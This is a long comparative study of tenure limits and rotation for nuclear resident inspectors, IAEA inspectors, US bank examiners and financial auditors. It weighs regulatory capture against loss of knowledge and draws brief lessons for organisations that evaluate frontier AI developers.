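The NRC can appoint a reactor resident's successor up to 12 months before the outgoing inspector leaves. Its *Resident Inspector Site Turnover* (2025) sets out how the two transfer their duties. The often-quoted overlap of about three months comes from the NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026), which covers residents at certain nuclear fuel facilities. At those facilities, the regional head must approve any overlap longer than six months. The NRC acknowledges that a long handover is often unrealistic when an inspector leaves suddenly.

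### From five years to ten

Until the late 1990s, resident inspectors could stay at a plant for up to five years. NRC staff wrote in a paper to the commissioners that this policy "appears to have contributed" to residents' objectivity (NRC 1997). But they were preparing a trial of a seven-year limit and wanted to balance objectivity against continuity of expertise. They had not yet decided how to assess the effects of the extra time on site.

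In vote comments published by the NRC (1999), a commissioner blamed very high turnover for the slow improvement in resident inspectors' experience and urged the agency to use retention bonuses more widely.

The NRC loosened the rule again in 2024 by letting senior managers approve repeat postings at the same plant, even without an assignment elsewhere in between, but chapter 0102 still contained the flat seven-year limit. Someone then complained about an inspector who had been a resident at one plant, spent several years as an NRC engineer on matters involving its owner, and then become a resident at a neighbouring plant run by the same company. The Inspector General found no breach of policy, but said that the two chapters were inconsistent and that this could create the appearance of a conflict of interest. In response, the NRC removed the flat limit from chapter 0102 and kept the more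 flexible version.

On 16 September 2025, the commissioners extended the limit to ten years. *Staff Requirements*, the record of the decision by the NRC's secretary, Safford (2025), gives one reason: "to address the continued difficulty in staffing resident inspector program positions". Residents live near their plants, so the old limit forced them to move house at least every seven years. In *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, Hanson (2025) argued that having to move made it hard to fill the posts and keep people in them. The commissioners also approved up to three years of full-time telework at the end of a posting, to spare inspectors and their families an unnecessary move.

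The NRC's staff concluded that existing safeguards were sufficient to detect any loss of objectivity from longer postings, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025). However, a manager will find it much harder to notice a question that an inspector never asked than to notice an inspector arguing the company's case.

None of these published reasons is based on a measured loss of objectivity after five, seven or ten years. The commissioners later ordered an assessment of the ten-year limit, but only of its effect on recruitment and retention. The NRC also has a metric called "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience". As its name suggests, it concerns whether residents gain experience elsewhere, not whether they become more lenient. The metric received the worst rating, red, for 2025, which Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor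 Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, attributes to that year's government shutdown.

The NRC could test whether inspectors grow more lenient the longer they stay, because it tracks how long each resident has been at a site and publishes inspection findings. If they do, they should report fewer findings over time, and findings should rise when a successor arrives. The same pattern could appear without leniency, since a plant may improve under a good inspector, and a newcomer may report things that the predecessor rightly judged trivial. Still, it would be better evidence than the NRC has offered for any of its three limits.

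### How long inspectors actually stay

According to the NRC, the median senior resident in 2002 had about six years' experience as a resident, three of them at the current site. These inspectors were still in post, so three years was not the length of a typical posting. If all postings were equally long and had started at evenly spread dates, a median of three years served would imply postings of six years. If inspectors instead left at a constant rate regardless of time served, the average posting would be about 4.3 years (3 divided by the natural logarithm of 2). Both estimates are below the seven-year limit, which suggests that promotions, transfers and resignations ended more postings than the limit did.

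The NRC now gathers much better data on its resident inspectors. Under its *Resident Inspector Retention and Recruitment Program Monitoring and Assessment* (2024), regional offices report how long each resident has been at their current site, exceptions to the limit, and repeat postings. The spreadsheet behind these reports is not public. Departing residents can give their reasons for leaving in an anonymous survey, whose options include childcare, not wanting to relocate, and managers who put the industry ahead of safety.

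Recruitment seems to have been a bigger problem than retention. The Inspector General found that the NRC as a whole retained staff well but took an average of 148 days to hire someone in fiscal year 2023, against a federal standard of 80. At a June 2025 meeting, NRC officials said they expected about 10.8 percent of staff to leave that fiscal year, more than in previous years, while a hiring freeze was in place. Seven resident offices fell below 90 percent staffed in 2025, although Aird describes this as an improvement.

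Delays in replacing inspectors make the case for a ten-year limit stronger than the lack of evidence on objectivity would suggest. When an agency takes months to replace people, a tenure limit can leave a plant with no experienced inspector, and a vacant post is worse than an inspector who is slightly too friendly. Evaluation organisations with only a handful of people who can assess frontier AI models would face the same problem.

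### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing the reactor vessel lid at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, found a cavity where boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the coolant. The damage had built up over years while NRC resident inspectors worked at the plant.

In *Degradation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Lessons-Learned Report* (2002), the NRC's own task force concluded that the NRC and the industry had not followed up on similar problems at other plants, that the company had not paid enough attention to safety issues, and that the NRC had failed to put together information it already had. This explanation differs from one that blames inspectors for growing too comfortable.

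Vacancies were part of the problem. For part of the late 1990s the plant had one resident instead of two, and the regional office was preoccupied with other troubled plants. The task force recommended that the NRC set minimum staffing levels for residents. A stricter tenure limit would have created more vacancies.

The inspectors also lacked the right expertise. They knew that boric acid was fouling the air coolers around the reactor and that rust-coloured particles were clogging the radiation monitors' filters, so staff had to change the filters unusually often. But they did not connect these signs with corrosion of the lid. The task force recommended training inspectors in the effects of boric acid, which is knowledge they can use at any plant.

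Insulation and other structures hid most of the lid, and FirstEnergy, the operator, had repeatedly postponed cutting larger openings through which to inspect it. In 2006 the company admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the lid's condition, and agreed to pay $28 million. But the NRC's Inspector General reported in 2003 that a company document describing red-brown deposits on the lid had been available to inspectors in 2000, and they had not pursued it.

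Familiarity may still have played some part. Many engineers believed that the acid would dry into harmless crystals on such a hot surface, and NRC staff, who largely shared this belief, may have adopted it from the industry. But NRC staff who had never been posted to Davis-Besse believed it too, so a new resident inspector would probably have arrived with the same assumption. An inspector with more years at the plant might have noticed how abnormal the filter changes were, or might have got used to them. Davis-Besse is therefore poor evidence for a tenure limit, and better evidence for full staffing, specialist training and a second check by someone from outside the site.

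### The 2025–2026 overhaul

The NRC has since reduced the number of outsiders who visit. A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, and a May 2025 executive order prompted it to review its whole reactor inspection programme, and the commissioners approved changes to it in March 2026. The NRC estimates that the changes will cut routine inspection hours by 38 percent. *NRC adopts ROP updates*, in Nuclear News, reports that each operating plant keeps at least two residents, whose presence should reduce the need for regional inspections. The NRC will also inspect remotely where documents and interviews are enough (NRC, 2026).

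One of the affected inspections examines how well a plant finds and fixes its own problems, which Davis-Besse failed to do. The NRC will now carry it out every three years, with two fewer people and a narrower scope.

Each of these changes may be reasonable alone, particularly at plants with good records. But under the ten-year limit, a resident can also stay longer, while fewer colleagues from elsewhere visit to examine the same plant. Those visits are one of the main ways to discover that a resident has stopped noticing something.

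The overhaul will also make the effect of the longer limit harder to measure. The NRC raised the threshold for reporting minor problems and expects fewer findings of very low safety significance. If findings fall over the next few years, it will be hard to tell whether inspectors became more lenient, spent fewer hours inspecting or applied the new threshold.

### How the International Atomic Energy Agency assigns inspectors

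The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, relies mainly on visiting inspectors, who travel from Vienna or from regional offices in Toronto and Tokyo. It chooses them from a list of people approved for each country. The IAEA generally limits professional staff to seven years of employment, but that limit applies to time at the agency, not time spent inspecting one country or plant.

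Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the government of an inspected country can object to an inspector when the IAEA proposes them or at any later time, and the IAEA must then propose someone else. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its approval of several inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said they made up about a third of the core group of its most experienced inspectors for Iran.

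A host that can veto individual inspectors can force rotation whenever it likes, and can target the inspectors who know the most. American nuclear plants have no such veto over their resident inspectors. OpenAI approves each assessor before they start, so its position is closer to Iran's than to an American plant's, at least when an evaluator wants to send someone new.

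## Bank examiners: rotation at large banks and the knowledge it costs

American bank regulators usually replace the head of a large bank's examination team after five years, to prevent capture. But supervision can suffer when a regulator loses people who know a bank, and one such case is well documented. The best-known cases of both problems come from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the reorganisation that followed the capture case contributed to the loss of knowledge.

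### How examiners are stationed

Three federal agencies supervise American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) oversees national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Federal Reserve divide the state-chartered banks between them, and the Federal Reserve also oversees the holding companies that own banks. A group such as JPMorgan Chase therefore deals with an OCC team for its main bank and a Federal Reserve team for its parent company.

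In March 2018 the OCC had about 720 examiners for 20 large banks, an average of 36 per bank, according to *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor of federal agencies. Each team covers one bank and works either on the bank's premises or from an OCC office. An examiner-in-charge heads the team and oversees team leads, who each cover one kind of risk, such as credit. The law requires a full on-site examination every 12 months. In practice the team carries out a series of narrower examinations through the year and meets the bank's managers in between.

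The Federal Reserve gives individual teams less power. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2017) describes the Fed's programme for the largest firms, which then covered 13 companies, nine of them supervised from New York. Each company had a dedicated team, while other groups each examined a single subject, such as capital, across several companies. A national committee approved the final ratings. A team leader who had grown too close to a bank could soften the findings that reached the committee, but could not decide the rating alone.

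Regulators disagree about whether examiners should work inside the bank. In 2013 a group of foreign supervisors, reviewing the OCC at its request, warned that examiners could "get stale" and become too familiar with a bank's middle managers. They recommended moving teams to shared OCC offices where practicable. The OCC started to do so but reversed course in 2017, when its head said moving resident examiners off site was not practical. That year, Federal Reserve officials told GAO they were increasingly moving staff out of the banks, partly to reduce cultural capture. Moving examiners off site is a milder remedy than rotation because they see less of the bank's staff but keep the same assignment and most of their knowledge of the bank.

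### The rotation rules

The five-year rule applies mainly to team leaders. The table lists the American rules as GAO reported them between 2017 and 2024, and the European Central Bank's rule from its *Guide to Banking Supervision* (2014).

| Agency | Who must move | Limit | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Managers of large-bank teams | 5 years | Intended to bring "fresh eyes" |
| OCC | Examiners-in-charge of large banks | 5 years | Must go to a different bank |
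| OCC | Team leads at large banks | 10 years | May take another team at the same bank |
| FDIC | Examiners-in-charge of large banks | 5 years | At least 24 months away from that bank |
| FDIC | Examiners-in-charge of small banks | 2 consecutive examinations | Formal rule since 2019 |
| European Central Bank | Heads of joint supervisory teams | 3 to 5 years | Depends on the bank's risk and complexity |

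The OCC's rule for team leads is weak. OCC officials told GAO that an examiner could lead a bank's credit risk team for ten years and then its asset management team for another ten. The move would change the examiner's subject and some of the people they deal with, but they could still spend twenty years with one company. The four deputy comptrollers, who each oversee a group of large banks, had no limit, but this made little difference at the time because they had served about three and a half years on average.

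Most OCC staff in large-bank supervision did not have to rotate either. The policy covered managers responsible for day-to-day decisions, who made up 23.2 percent of the staff. The rest came under a union agreement that excluded them from the policy. OCC officials wanted to extend the policy to them but had not set a date.

This division preserves a lot of knowledge. When the examiner-in-charge leaves, the examiners who know the bank's loan files and computer systems can stay, and the new leader can question them. But a leader mostly sees what those examiners choose to report. If they have come to accept a weak practice as normal, the new leader may never hear about it.

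Even a tenure limit that applies only to team leaders causes regular disruption. With 20 large banks and a five-year limit, the OCC must appoint an average of at least four new examiners-in-charge a year. At any given time, at least a fifth of those banks have an examiner-in-charge who is in their first year there.

The FDIC's small-bank rule sets its limit in examinations instead of years. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2020) reports that the FDIC examines these banks every 12 to 18 months, and that a state agency may carry out every other examination. An examiner could therefore lead two FDIC examinations of a bank up to three years apart. This kind of limit would suit AI evaluators who return for a series of short assessments.

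In addition to setting time limits, the European Central Bank usually chooses a team head from a different country than the bank the team supervises. Someone who trained and worked elsewhere is less likely to already have friends among the bank's managers.

### Capture at the New York Fed

After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a former banker who taught at Columbia Business School, what its supervisors should learn from it. In his internal 2009 report, he wrote that examiners were afraid to speak up, and that layers of review and a search for consensus diluted their findings. Some of the staff he interviewed thought supervisors deferred too much to banks and so were less forceful in finding and pursuing problems. One supervisor reported seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

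A five-year limit cannot prevent an influence that takes hold in three weeks. If new examiners learned deference that quickly, they probably learned it from colleagues at the New York Fed as well as from bankers, and they would have had the same colleagues after moving to another bank.

Beim told a Senate hearing in November 2014 that the New York Fed had suffered from "weak" capture. GAO explains that weak capture makes regulation less effective, while strong capture undermines the public interest so completely that Congress would have to replace the agency. Beim's evidence came largely from interviews, which are good at showing how an organisation feels to its staff but cannot show how many findings were suppressed out of deference, or whether examiners who had spent longer at a bank were more deferential.

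The New York Fed was already trying to change when Carmen Segarra secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. It had hired Segarra, a lawyer, in October 2011 as a specialist in legal and compliance risk and assigned her to Goldman Sachs. It dismissed her in May 2012. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* released parts of the recordings in September 2014.

Some of the recordings concern a deal in which Goldman was to hold shares for the Spanish bank Santander, which wanted to strengthen its reported capital. The head of the New York Fed's team at Goldman thought the deal legal but "shady" and planned to challenge Goldman about it, but in the meeting his team raised the matter only mildly. Afterwards, one colleague worried that too much criticism might discourage Goldman from volunteering such information in future. Relying on a company for information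 can make overseers less willing to challenge it, even if they neither like the company nor want a job there.

Segarra also concluded that Goldman lacked a proper company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed and pressed her to change her finding. She refused, and later claimed in a lawsuit that she was fired for refusing. The New York Fed rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision and said it had dismissed her only for her performance. Goldman said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts. American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture* notes that a court dismissed the suit. The court found that her claim did not fit the law she relied on, and did not decide whether her finding about Goldman was right.

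The recordings are evidence of deference in particular meetings, but they provide little evidence about the effects of tenure, and journalists selected the extracts the public heard. Segarra had been there for only seven months, and her case suggests that a newcomer can notice a problem and still fail to get it into the record. Bringing in new examiners is of limited use if their superiors can overrule their findings without explaining why.

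Later reviews found that how a team worked depended heavily on its leader. The Federal Reserve's inspector general reported in 2016 that some managers in New York forbade their staff to meet the bank without them and required little documentation, while others encouraged open discussion. Examiners and managers told GAO in 2017 that the team's senior officer still set the tone. Replacing a leader who has that much influence over what a team will say could greatly improve or worsen the team's work.

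### The London Whale

The New York Fed reorganised its supervision group in 2011 in response to Beim's report. Its president said the aim was to promote unbiased analysis and professional objectivity, according to GAO. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out, lost about $6.2 billion in the "London Whale" trades. The trades were in credit derivatives, which are contracts that pay out according to whether borrowers default.

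The Federal Reserve's inspector general published an evaluation of the New York Fed's supervision of that office in October 2014. It gave the following sequence:

- In 2008, the New York Fed's team at JPMorgan planned a review of the office's trading for its own profit. It never carried out the review.
- In 2009, a Federal Reserve team comparing several banks recommended a full examination of the office. No examination followed.
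- In 2010, the JPMorgan team planned an examination of how the office was governed and how it managed risk. This did not take place either.
- In 2011, the reorganisation led to heavy turnover in the JPMorgan team, which lost much of its knowledge of the office.
- In 2012, the trades went wrong.

The New York Fed also failed to discuss these concerns with the OCC, which supervised the bank that contained the office. The inspector general could not say whether any of the missed examinations would have uncovered the trades that caused the loss.

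Turnover explains only part of this failure. The team had passed up three chances to examine the office before the reorganisation, while its experienced members were still there. Nobody can know whether those members, had they stayed, would have pursued the old concerns in 2011 or kept treating other work as more urgent. But their successors had less reason to ask about the office, because they didn't know what had worried earlier examiners.

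The reorganisation also replaced many people at about the same time, which is much more turnover than an ordinary rotation rule would produce. A five-year limit on the team's manager leaves the rest of the team in place. The case is therefore weak evidence against replacing one leader, but much stronger evidence against replacing a whole team at once. An organisation that responds to signs of capture by replacing a whole team should expect to lose track of unfinished work.

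A written list of cancelled examinations, with the concern behind each and the reason for dropping it, could have preserved the most important knowledge. It would have had far fewer drawbacks than keeping everyone in place, and it would have shown the cancellations to someone with no stake in them. An AI evaluator's list should include any planned check that the developer dropped midway, such as METR's check on Anthropic's computing power.

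### What Congress's auditors found

GAO reviewed the Federal Reserve in 2017, the OCC in 2019 and the FDIC in 2020. It treated rotation as one of several ways to limit any one employee's influence, along with independent review, records of disagreement and records of contact with the bank. All three agencies had rotation rules for senior examiners, and GAO's most serious criticisms concerned the other safeguards.

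GAO found that the Federal Reserve had no regular way of checking how staff carried out the policies of its large-bank programme. It also found that the four Reserve Banks involved kept uneven records of how they settled disagreements over findings. Some had improved, with New York beginning to require a template recording what changed in these discussions and Richmond requiring someone to take notes. Beim had blamed layers of review for weakening findings, while GAO counted review as protection against capture. Both can be right, because review by several people makes it harder for one captured examiner to suppress a finding but also gives more people a chance to weaken it. Nobody can tell which happened without a record of the discussions.

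The OCC had the best evidence that it enforced rotation. Supervisors entered staff assignments in a database, and the agency's risk office checked compliance every quarter. But the risk office used only one other measure of capture, the tone of press coverage about the OCC. GAO considered this too narrow. An agency can know that every examiner-in-charge left on time without knowing how they judged the bank. A regulator can easily come to rely on rotation figures because they are simple to collect.

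GAO also found that the OCC was destroying evidence that might have revealed capture. In two of the three examinations whose files GAO reviewed, examiners had proposed formal demands for correction that did not appear in the final letter to the bank, and the files did not document how the team had decided to drop them. In one examination, file names indicated that the final letter was the ninth draft, and the OCC's rules had required staff to delete the earlier eight.

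OCC staff told GAO that bank officials sometimes bypassed the examiners and contacted senior OCC executives directly about supervisory matters. A few said that some executives preferred to deal with the bank themselves and might not tell the examination team. These executives included the deputy comptrollers, who were exempt from the rotation policy. A bank that can appeal privately to an executive has less need to win over the examiner.

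The OCC at first disagreed with five of GAO's nine recommendations. It argued, for instance, that recording internal deliberations would take time away from supervision. But by 2022 it had changed its template so that examiners must explain why a proposed demand was left out of the final letter. GAO lists seven of the nine as implemented. The two still open concern tracking informal advice to banks and checking examiners for conflicts of interest when assigning them.

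The requirement to explain dropped findings helps with both problems at the New York Fed. A reviewer can check the explanations for signs of deference, and a new examiner can learn from them what worried the old one. Rotation loses more knowledge when drafts are deleted, because the departing examiner's memory is then the only record of why the team left something out.

The FDIC had a similar weakness. For banks with satisfactory ratings, it generally deleted examination papers after one examination cycle and kept only the final report. GAO pointed out that this made it hard to investigate long-term patterns. GAO also reviewed five serious concerns that the FDIC had recorded as resolved. The tracking system did not contain enough information to understand how the bank had satisfied the FDIC in any of the five cases, and in two the bank had only promised future action. A newly rotated examiner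 would have been unable to tell from these records whether the work marked "completed" had been done.

GAO described the FDIC's rotation rules but did not report how often the agency broke them. Rotation at small banks was largely an informal practice until 2019, so there was no firm rule to enforce before then. GAO's findings on the Federal Reserve also focused on other controls, such as records of where departing supervisors went to work, which were incomplete. The OCC was the only agency for which GAO described regular checks on whether examiners had actually rotated.

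### The dispute over FDIC case managers

GAO examined rotation again after several banks failed in 2023. Its *Bank Supervision* (2024) criticised the FDIC for not limiting how long case managers can stay assigned to the same large bank. A case manager works from a regional office, coordinates all communication with the bank, and reviews the examiners' draft report, so they can change the findings without having carried out the examination.

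GAO selected four banks for its interviews at the FDIC. Examiners at two of them said that substantial changes or deletions had been made to their reports without their input. One examiner-in-charge learned that findings had been removed only on seeing the final report as it went to the bank. Examiners from two banks also described biased behaviour by case managers, including informal meetings with the bank that may not have been appropriate.

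The FDIC rejected the recommendation. It argued that case managers were a defence against captured examiners, and that GAO had treated them that way in 2020. It added that case managers visited banks only for occasional meetings, and that GAO's comparison was unclear because the other two agencies had no equivalent job. The FDIC also complained that some findings seemed to rest only on interviews with individual examiners. GAO replied that it had promised examiners anonymity because they feared retaliation, and had then put follow-up questions to FDIC managers. But it narrowed its recommendation to the largest banks, accepting that a rule for all case managers could be onerous.

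The FDIC is right that this evidence is thin, since interviews about a few banks cannot establish how common the problem is or whether long-serving case managers behave worse. But the agency's main argument does not answer the concern, because a case manager who checks others for capture can also be captured, and one with the power to alter findings may do more damage than an examiner who misses a problem. Working from another building reduces daily contact but does not end the case manager's close relationship with the bank's executives.

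The recommendation was still open in June 2026, and GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) urged the FDIC's chairman to act on it. By then the FDIC had adopted a separate GAO proposal that managers consult the examination team before making substantive changes to findings. That may be the more useful reform, because the team can see a biased change however long the case manager has held the job. At an AI evaluator, the equivalent of a case manager would be whoever negotiates redactions and edits the final report, and a rule that covered only staff inside the developer would not apply to them.

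### Two regulators, one bank

*Inconsistent Regulators*, a 2014 paper by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, is the best-known statistical study of rotation among bank regulators. It compares state and federal agencies that take turns examining many state-chartered banks. The federal agency is either the FDIC or the Federal Reserve. State and federal examiners use the same rating scale, from 1 for the strongest banks to 5 for the weakest.

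Federal and state agencies take turns examining the same bank on a fixed schedule, so neither the bank nor the agencies choose whose turn it is according to the bank's health. If ratings regularly worsen at federal examinations and recover at state ones, the difference probably comes from the examining agency. Comparing average ratings across all banks would not show which agency was stricter, because one might examine weaker banks.

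Agarwal and his colleagues found that federal regulators downgraded banks almost twice as often as state regulators did. State regulators partly offset these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. Banks also reported worse loans and lower profits under federal examination, and held more capital relative to their risks. The leniency seems to have done harm, since banks in states whose regulators were more lenient than federal ones failed more often and were less likely to repay government assistance.

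The researchers linked the gap mainly to the weight that state regulators gave to local economic conditions, and partly to differences in resources. They found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient with banks because they hoped to work for them. A state regulator may be reluctant to restrict a local bank's lending during a downturn even if none of its staff like the bankers or want jobs from them.

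The study does not measure the effect of tenure. The federal and state agencies both keep returning to the same bank, so by the federal agency's tenth examination, the state agency has also done about ten. The gap between them could have been the same on the first visit. The study also compares agencies rather than individual examiners, so it cannot show whether an examiner becomes more lenient between their first year at a bank and their fifth.

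The evidence from banks does support having a second organisation examine the same company. A bank's rating depended partly on which agency was examining it, and nobody could have discovered this from one agency's ratings alone. If two AI evaluators alternated on the same question at the same developer, a persistent gap between their results would show that at least one was too strict or too lenient. Further evidence, such as later incidents, would be needed to tell which.

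Individual examiners differ too. In *Noisy Experts?* (2024), Sumit Agarwal, Bernardo Morais, Amit Seru and Kelly Shue found that who examined a bank helped predict its rating, even after accounting for the bank's finances. Examiners disagreed partly because they weighted the same issues differently, and their ratings relied heavily on subjective judgments of the bank's managers. So if a bank's rating falls when a new examiner takes over, the old one was not necessarily captured. The new examiner may just be stricter than the old one was even at the start of the posting.

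Little published research directly addresses examiner tenure. The agencies have the data to make the same before-and-after comparison that the NRC could make, since they know who led each examination and when rotation forced that examiner to leave. Researchers would need to include many changes of examiner so that strict and lenient newcomers averaged out. They would also have to exclude examiners who left early, since an examiner might leave because relations with the bank had gone wrong.

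### Staff losses in 2025 and 2026

The biggest recent change is a fall in the number of supervisors. The FDIC lost 20 percent of its staff in 2025, and its office for supervising complex banks lost roughly the same share, according to American Banker's *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns*. The agency planned more cuts for 2026. The FDIC inspector general's *Top Management and Performance Challenges 2025* (2026) notes that several senior executives have also left. The Federal Reserve announced in late 2025 that it would cut its supervision staff in Washington by about 30 percent by the end of 2026.

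At the FDIC's 2025 rate of loss, half of a team would leave in a little over three years and only about a third would remain after five, even if no rule required anyone to move. The agency loses as much knowledge of the bank through these departures as through planned rotation, and probably more, because it cannot choose who leaves or arrange for a successor to arrive first. These departures also protect poorly against capture, since the people who stay longest may be the ones most comfortable with the bank.

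GAO's proposal for case managers is harder to carry out in these conditions. If no experienced replacement is free, the FDIC might have to assign the bank to a case manager who already has too many banks, and who would therefore depend more on what the bank chose to tell them.

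## Financial auditors: changing the partner or changing the firm

Bank regulators rotate the examiner who leads a team, but the same agency keeps supervising the bank. In financial auditing, governments have also tried requiring companies to replace the whole audit firm. Companies listed on a stock exchange must by law hire an auditor to check whether their accounts are accurate. At the audit firm, a lead partner runs the audit and a review partner checks the lead partner's work. Partner rotation replaces one or both of them but keeps the same firm, junior staff and files, while firm rotation replaces the firm and everyone working on the audit.

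Researchers have studied tenure far more closely among auditors than among nuclear inspectors or bank examiners. In large American audits, requiring a new partner after five years seems to do little measurable harm or good. Requiring a new firm costs more, and a firm's audits are often weakest in its first years with a client. It is still uncertain whether mandatory firm rotation makes firms more independent.

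### The rules for partners and firms

The American accounting profession introduced partner rotation in the 1970s. Lead partners could serve on a client's audit for at most seven years and could return after two years away. Congress tightened the limit in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had collapsed. Lead and review partners must now leave after five consecutive years and stay away for five. Accountants call the time away a "cooling-off period", but it doesn't restrict taking a job at the client. Years in either role count towards the limit, so a partner can't restart the count by moving from reviewing an audit to leading it. A team lead at the OCC can roughly restart the count by changing teams at the same bank.

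Britain and Canada also let an audit partner serve for five years and then require five years off the audit, according to *Do Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure Influence Accruals Quality* (Biswas, Carey and Fu, 2025). Australia adopted a five-year limit in 2004 with a two-year break. It has since lengthened the break to three years and then to five.

American law puts no limit on how long a company may keep the same audit firm. In a survey for GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), America's thousand largest companies had kept their auditor for an average of 22 years. About a tenth had used the same firm for more than 50 years.

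The European Union limits how long both audit partners and audit firms can serve. Since June 2016, listed companies, banks and insurers have had to change audit firms after ten years, and the old firm cannot return for four. A member state may extend the limit to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender, or to 24 if two firms audit it jointly. Partners must leave the audit after seven years and cannot return for three. The firm must also rotate its other senior staff one person at a time, which avoids the kind of wholesale turnover that made the New York Fed's JPMorgan team lose its knowledge.

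The United States came closest to mandatory firm rotation in August 2011, when the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms, asked for public comments on the idea. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2013 to forbid such a rule. The Senate never passed the bill, but the PCAOB dropped the project without proposing a rule.

Several countries adopted firm rotation and then dropped it. *Auditor tenure and rotation* (Lennox, 2014) lists Austria, Spain and South Korea, as well as Canada and Singapore, which had applied it to banks. Spain's market regulator said the rule had already increased competition and that training a new team was expensive. Singapore suspended its rule during the 2008 financial crisis because of the cost. Lennox found these explanations unpersuasive because neither country addressed what would happen to audit quality. The American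 nuclear regulator similarly changed its tenure limit for staffing reasons.

### How researchers judge an audit

Researchers cannot directly observe whether an auditor was sceptical enough, so they look for signs of good or bad work. The table lists the five they use most.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | A company corrects accounts it has already published | Errors that nobody ever finds |
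| Audit adjustment | The auditor makes a company change its profit before publication | Errors the auditor overlooks or lets pass |
| Going-concern warning | The auditor warns that a company may soon fail | The quality of audits of healthy companies |
| Inspection finding | An inspector decides the auditor had too little evidence | Audits nobody inspected, and whether the accounts were wrong |
| Unusual accruals | A gap between profit and cash flow that the business doesn't explain | Whether the auditor or the company's managers caused it |

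Restatements are the easiest evidence to misread. If a new partner discovers an old error, the company announces the restatement during that partner's first year, even though the previous partner missed the error. Researchers therefore have to separate the year of the error from the year of the announcement.

Clients hate going-concern warnings, so issuing one is a natural test of an auditor's courage. But auditors have issued them before only about half of bankruptcies, according to the paper *There's No Place Like Home*. A failing client also has few future fees to offer, so an auditor who warns about it gives up less than one who challenges a thriving client.

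Most studies measure audit quality by accruals, which researchers can calculate from published accounts. Accruals are the weakest measure because, as Lennox points out, an honest manager can produce good accounts even when the auditor is careless.

### Relationships that last by choice

Geiger and Raghunandan (2002) studied American companies that went bankrupt between 1996 and 1998, and checked whether the auditor's last report before the bankruptcy had included a going-concern warning. Missing warnings were significantly more common in the early years of an engagement than later. This seems a strong argument against firm rotation, which would put more companies in those early years.

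A later study, *Auditor tenure and going concern opinions for bankrupt clients*, covered 401 bankruptcies from 2002 to 2008. It found the early weakness at smaller audit firms, but tenure made no significant difference at the four largest. The largest firms may have better methods for learning about a new client, or they may choose new clients more carefully.

That second possibility is an example of selection, the main problem in this research. When companies and auditors are free to part, those who stay together differ from those who separate. Lennox notes that companies that manipulate their earnings change auditors more often, sometimes to find a more lenient one, and that auditors tend to resign from clients with poor accounts. Such companies are therefore more likely to have a new auditor.

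Audit failures can be concentrated in an auditor's first years with a company even if auditors do not improve with experience. Suppose there are 100 companies and every audit is equally good. Twenty companies have unreliable accounts and change auditors every two years, while the other 80 are sound and change every ten. In any given year, 10 of the unreliable companies and 8 of the sound ones have a first-year auditor. Unreliable companies therefore make up 56 percent of first-year audits, although they are only 20 percent of all companies, and none of them keeps an auditor beyond the second year. Failures would cluster in those first two years, but forcing the 80 sound companies to change auditors more often would not cause any more failures.

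Selection can also make long tenure look worse than it is. In *Audit partner tenure and audit quality*, Carey and Simnett (2006) used Australian data from before partner rotation became compulsory. Partners who had served a client for more than seven years were less likely to issue a going-concern warning when the client was in distress. Their clients were also somewhat more likely to just beat an earnings target, which can be a sign of manipulated figures. The study found no similar link between long tenure and unusual accruals.

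This is the best-known evidence that partners grow lenient, and it covers longer tenures than researchers can now observe in most countries. But companies have little reason to replace a lenient partner, so long-serving partners may have been lenient from the start. Carey later reported, with Biswas and Fu, that the decline occurred only at audit firms outside the largest six.

In the United States, Manry, Mock and Turner (2008), in *Does increased Audit Partner Tenure reduce Audit Quality?*, found that unusual accruals, which can indicate lower audit quality, shrank as the partner's tenure lengthened. After they accounted for a client's size and risk, this held only for small clients whose partner had served more than seven years. The study had only 90 observations.

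A rule that forces people to leave removes much of the selection problem, because it sets the date when the relationship must end. Some selection remains, because the partners who reach the limit are those whom neither the client nor the firm replaced earlier. Of the 9,408 partner changes that Biswas and colleagues counted in Australia between 2004 and 2023, only 17 percent happened because the partner had reached the five-year limit. In 55 percent the partner left earlier but the firm stayed, and in 28 percent the company changed firms.

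### When a rule forces the partner out

*Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) uses an unusually direct measure of audit quality. China's finance ministry requires audit firms to report what each listed client's profit was before the audit, which shows when an auditor made the company change it. In data from 2006 to 2010 covering the years around a compulsory change of partner, these adjustments were more frequent in the new partner's first year, as one would expect from someone new to the accounts, and also in the old partner's last year.

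The increase in the last year is the more interesting result. Departing partners seem to have cleaned up the accounts before a colleague could find what they had missed, even though they might have been expected to lose interest. The end date would give them this motive only if they also expected a successor to examine the same client closely.

Rotation may help more where other checks on auditors are weak. In *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality* (2014), Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu followed 273 listed Chinese companies and found that audits improved in the three years after a forced change of partner. The improvement was greatest in provinces with weak legal institutions and many competing audit firms. They found no improvement where the law was more developed or a few large firms dominated the market.

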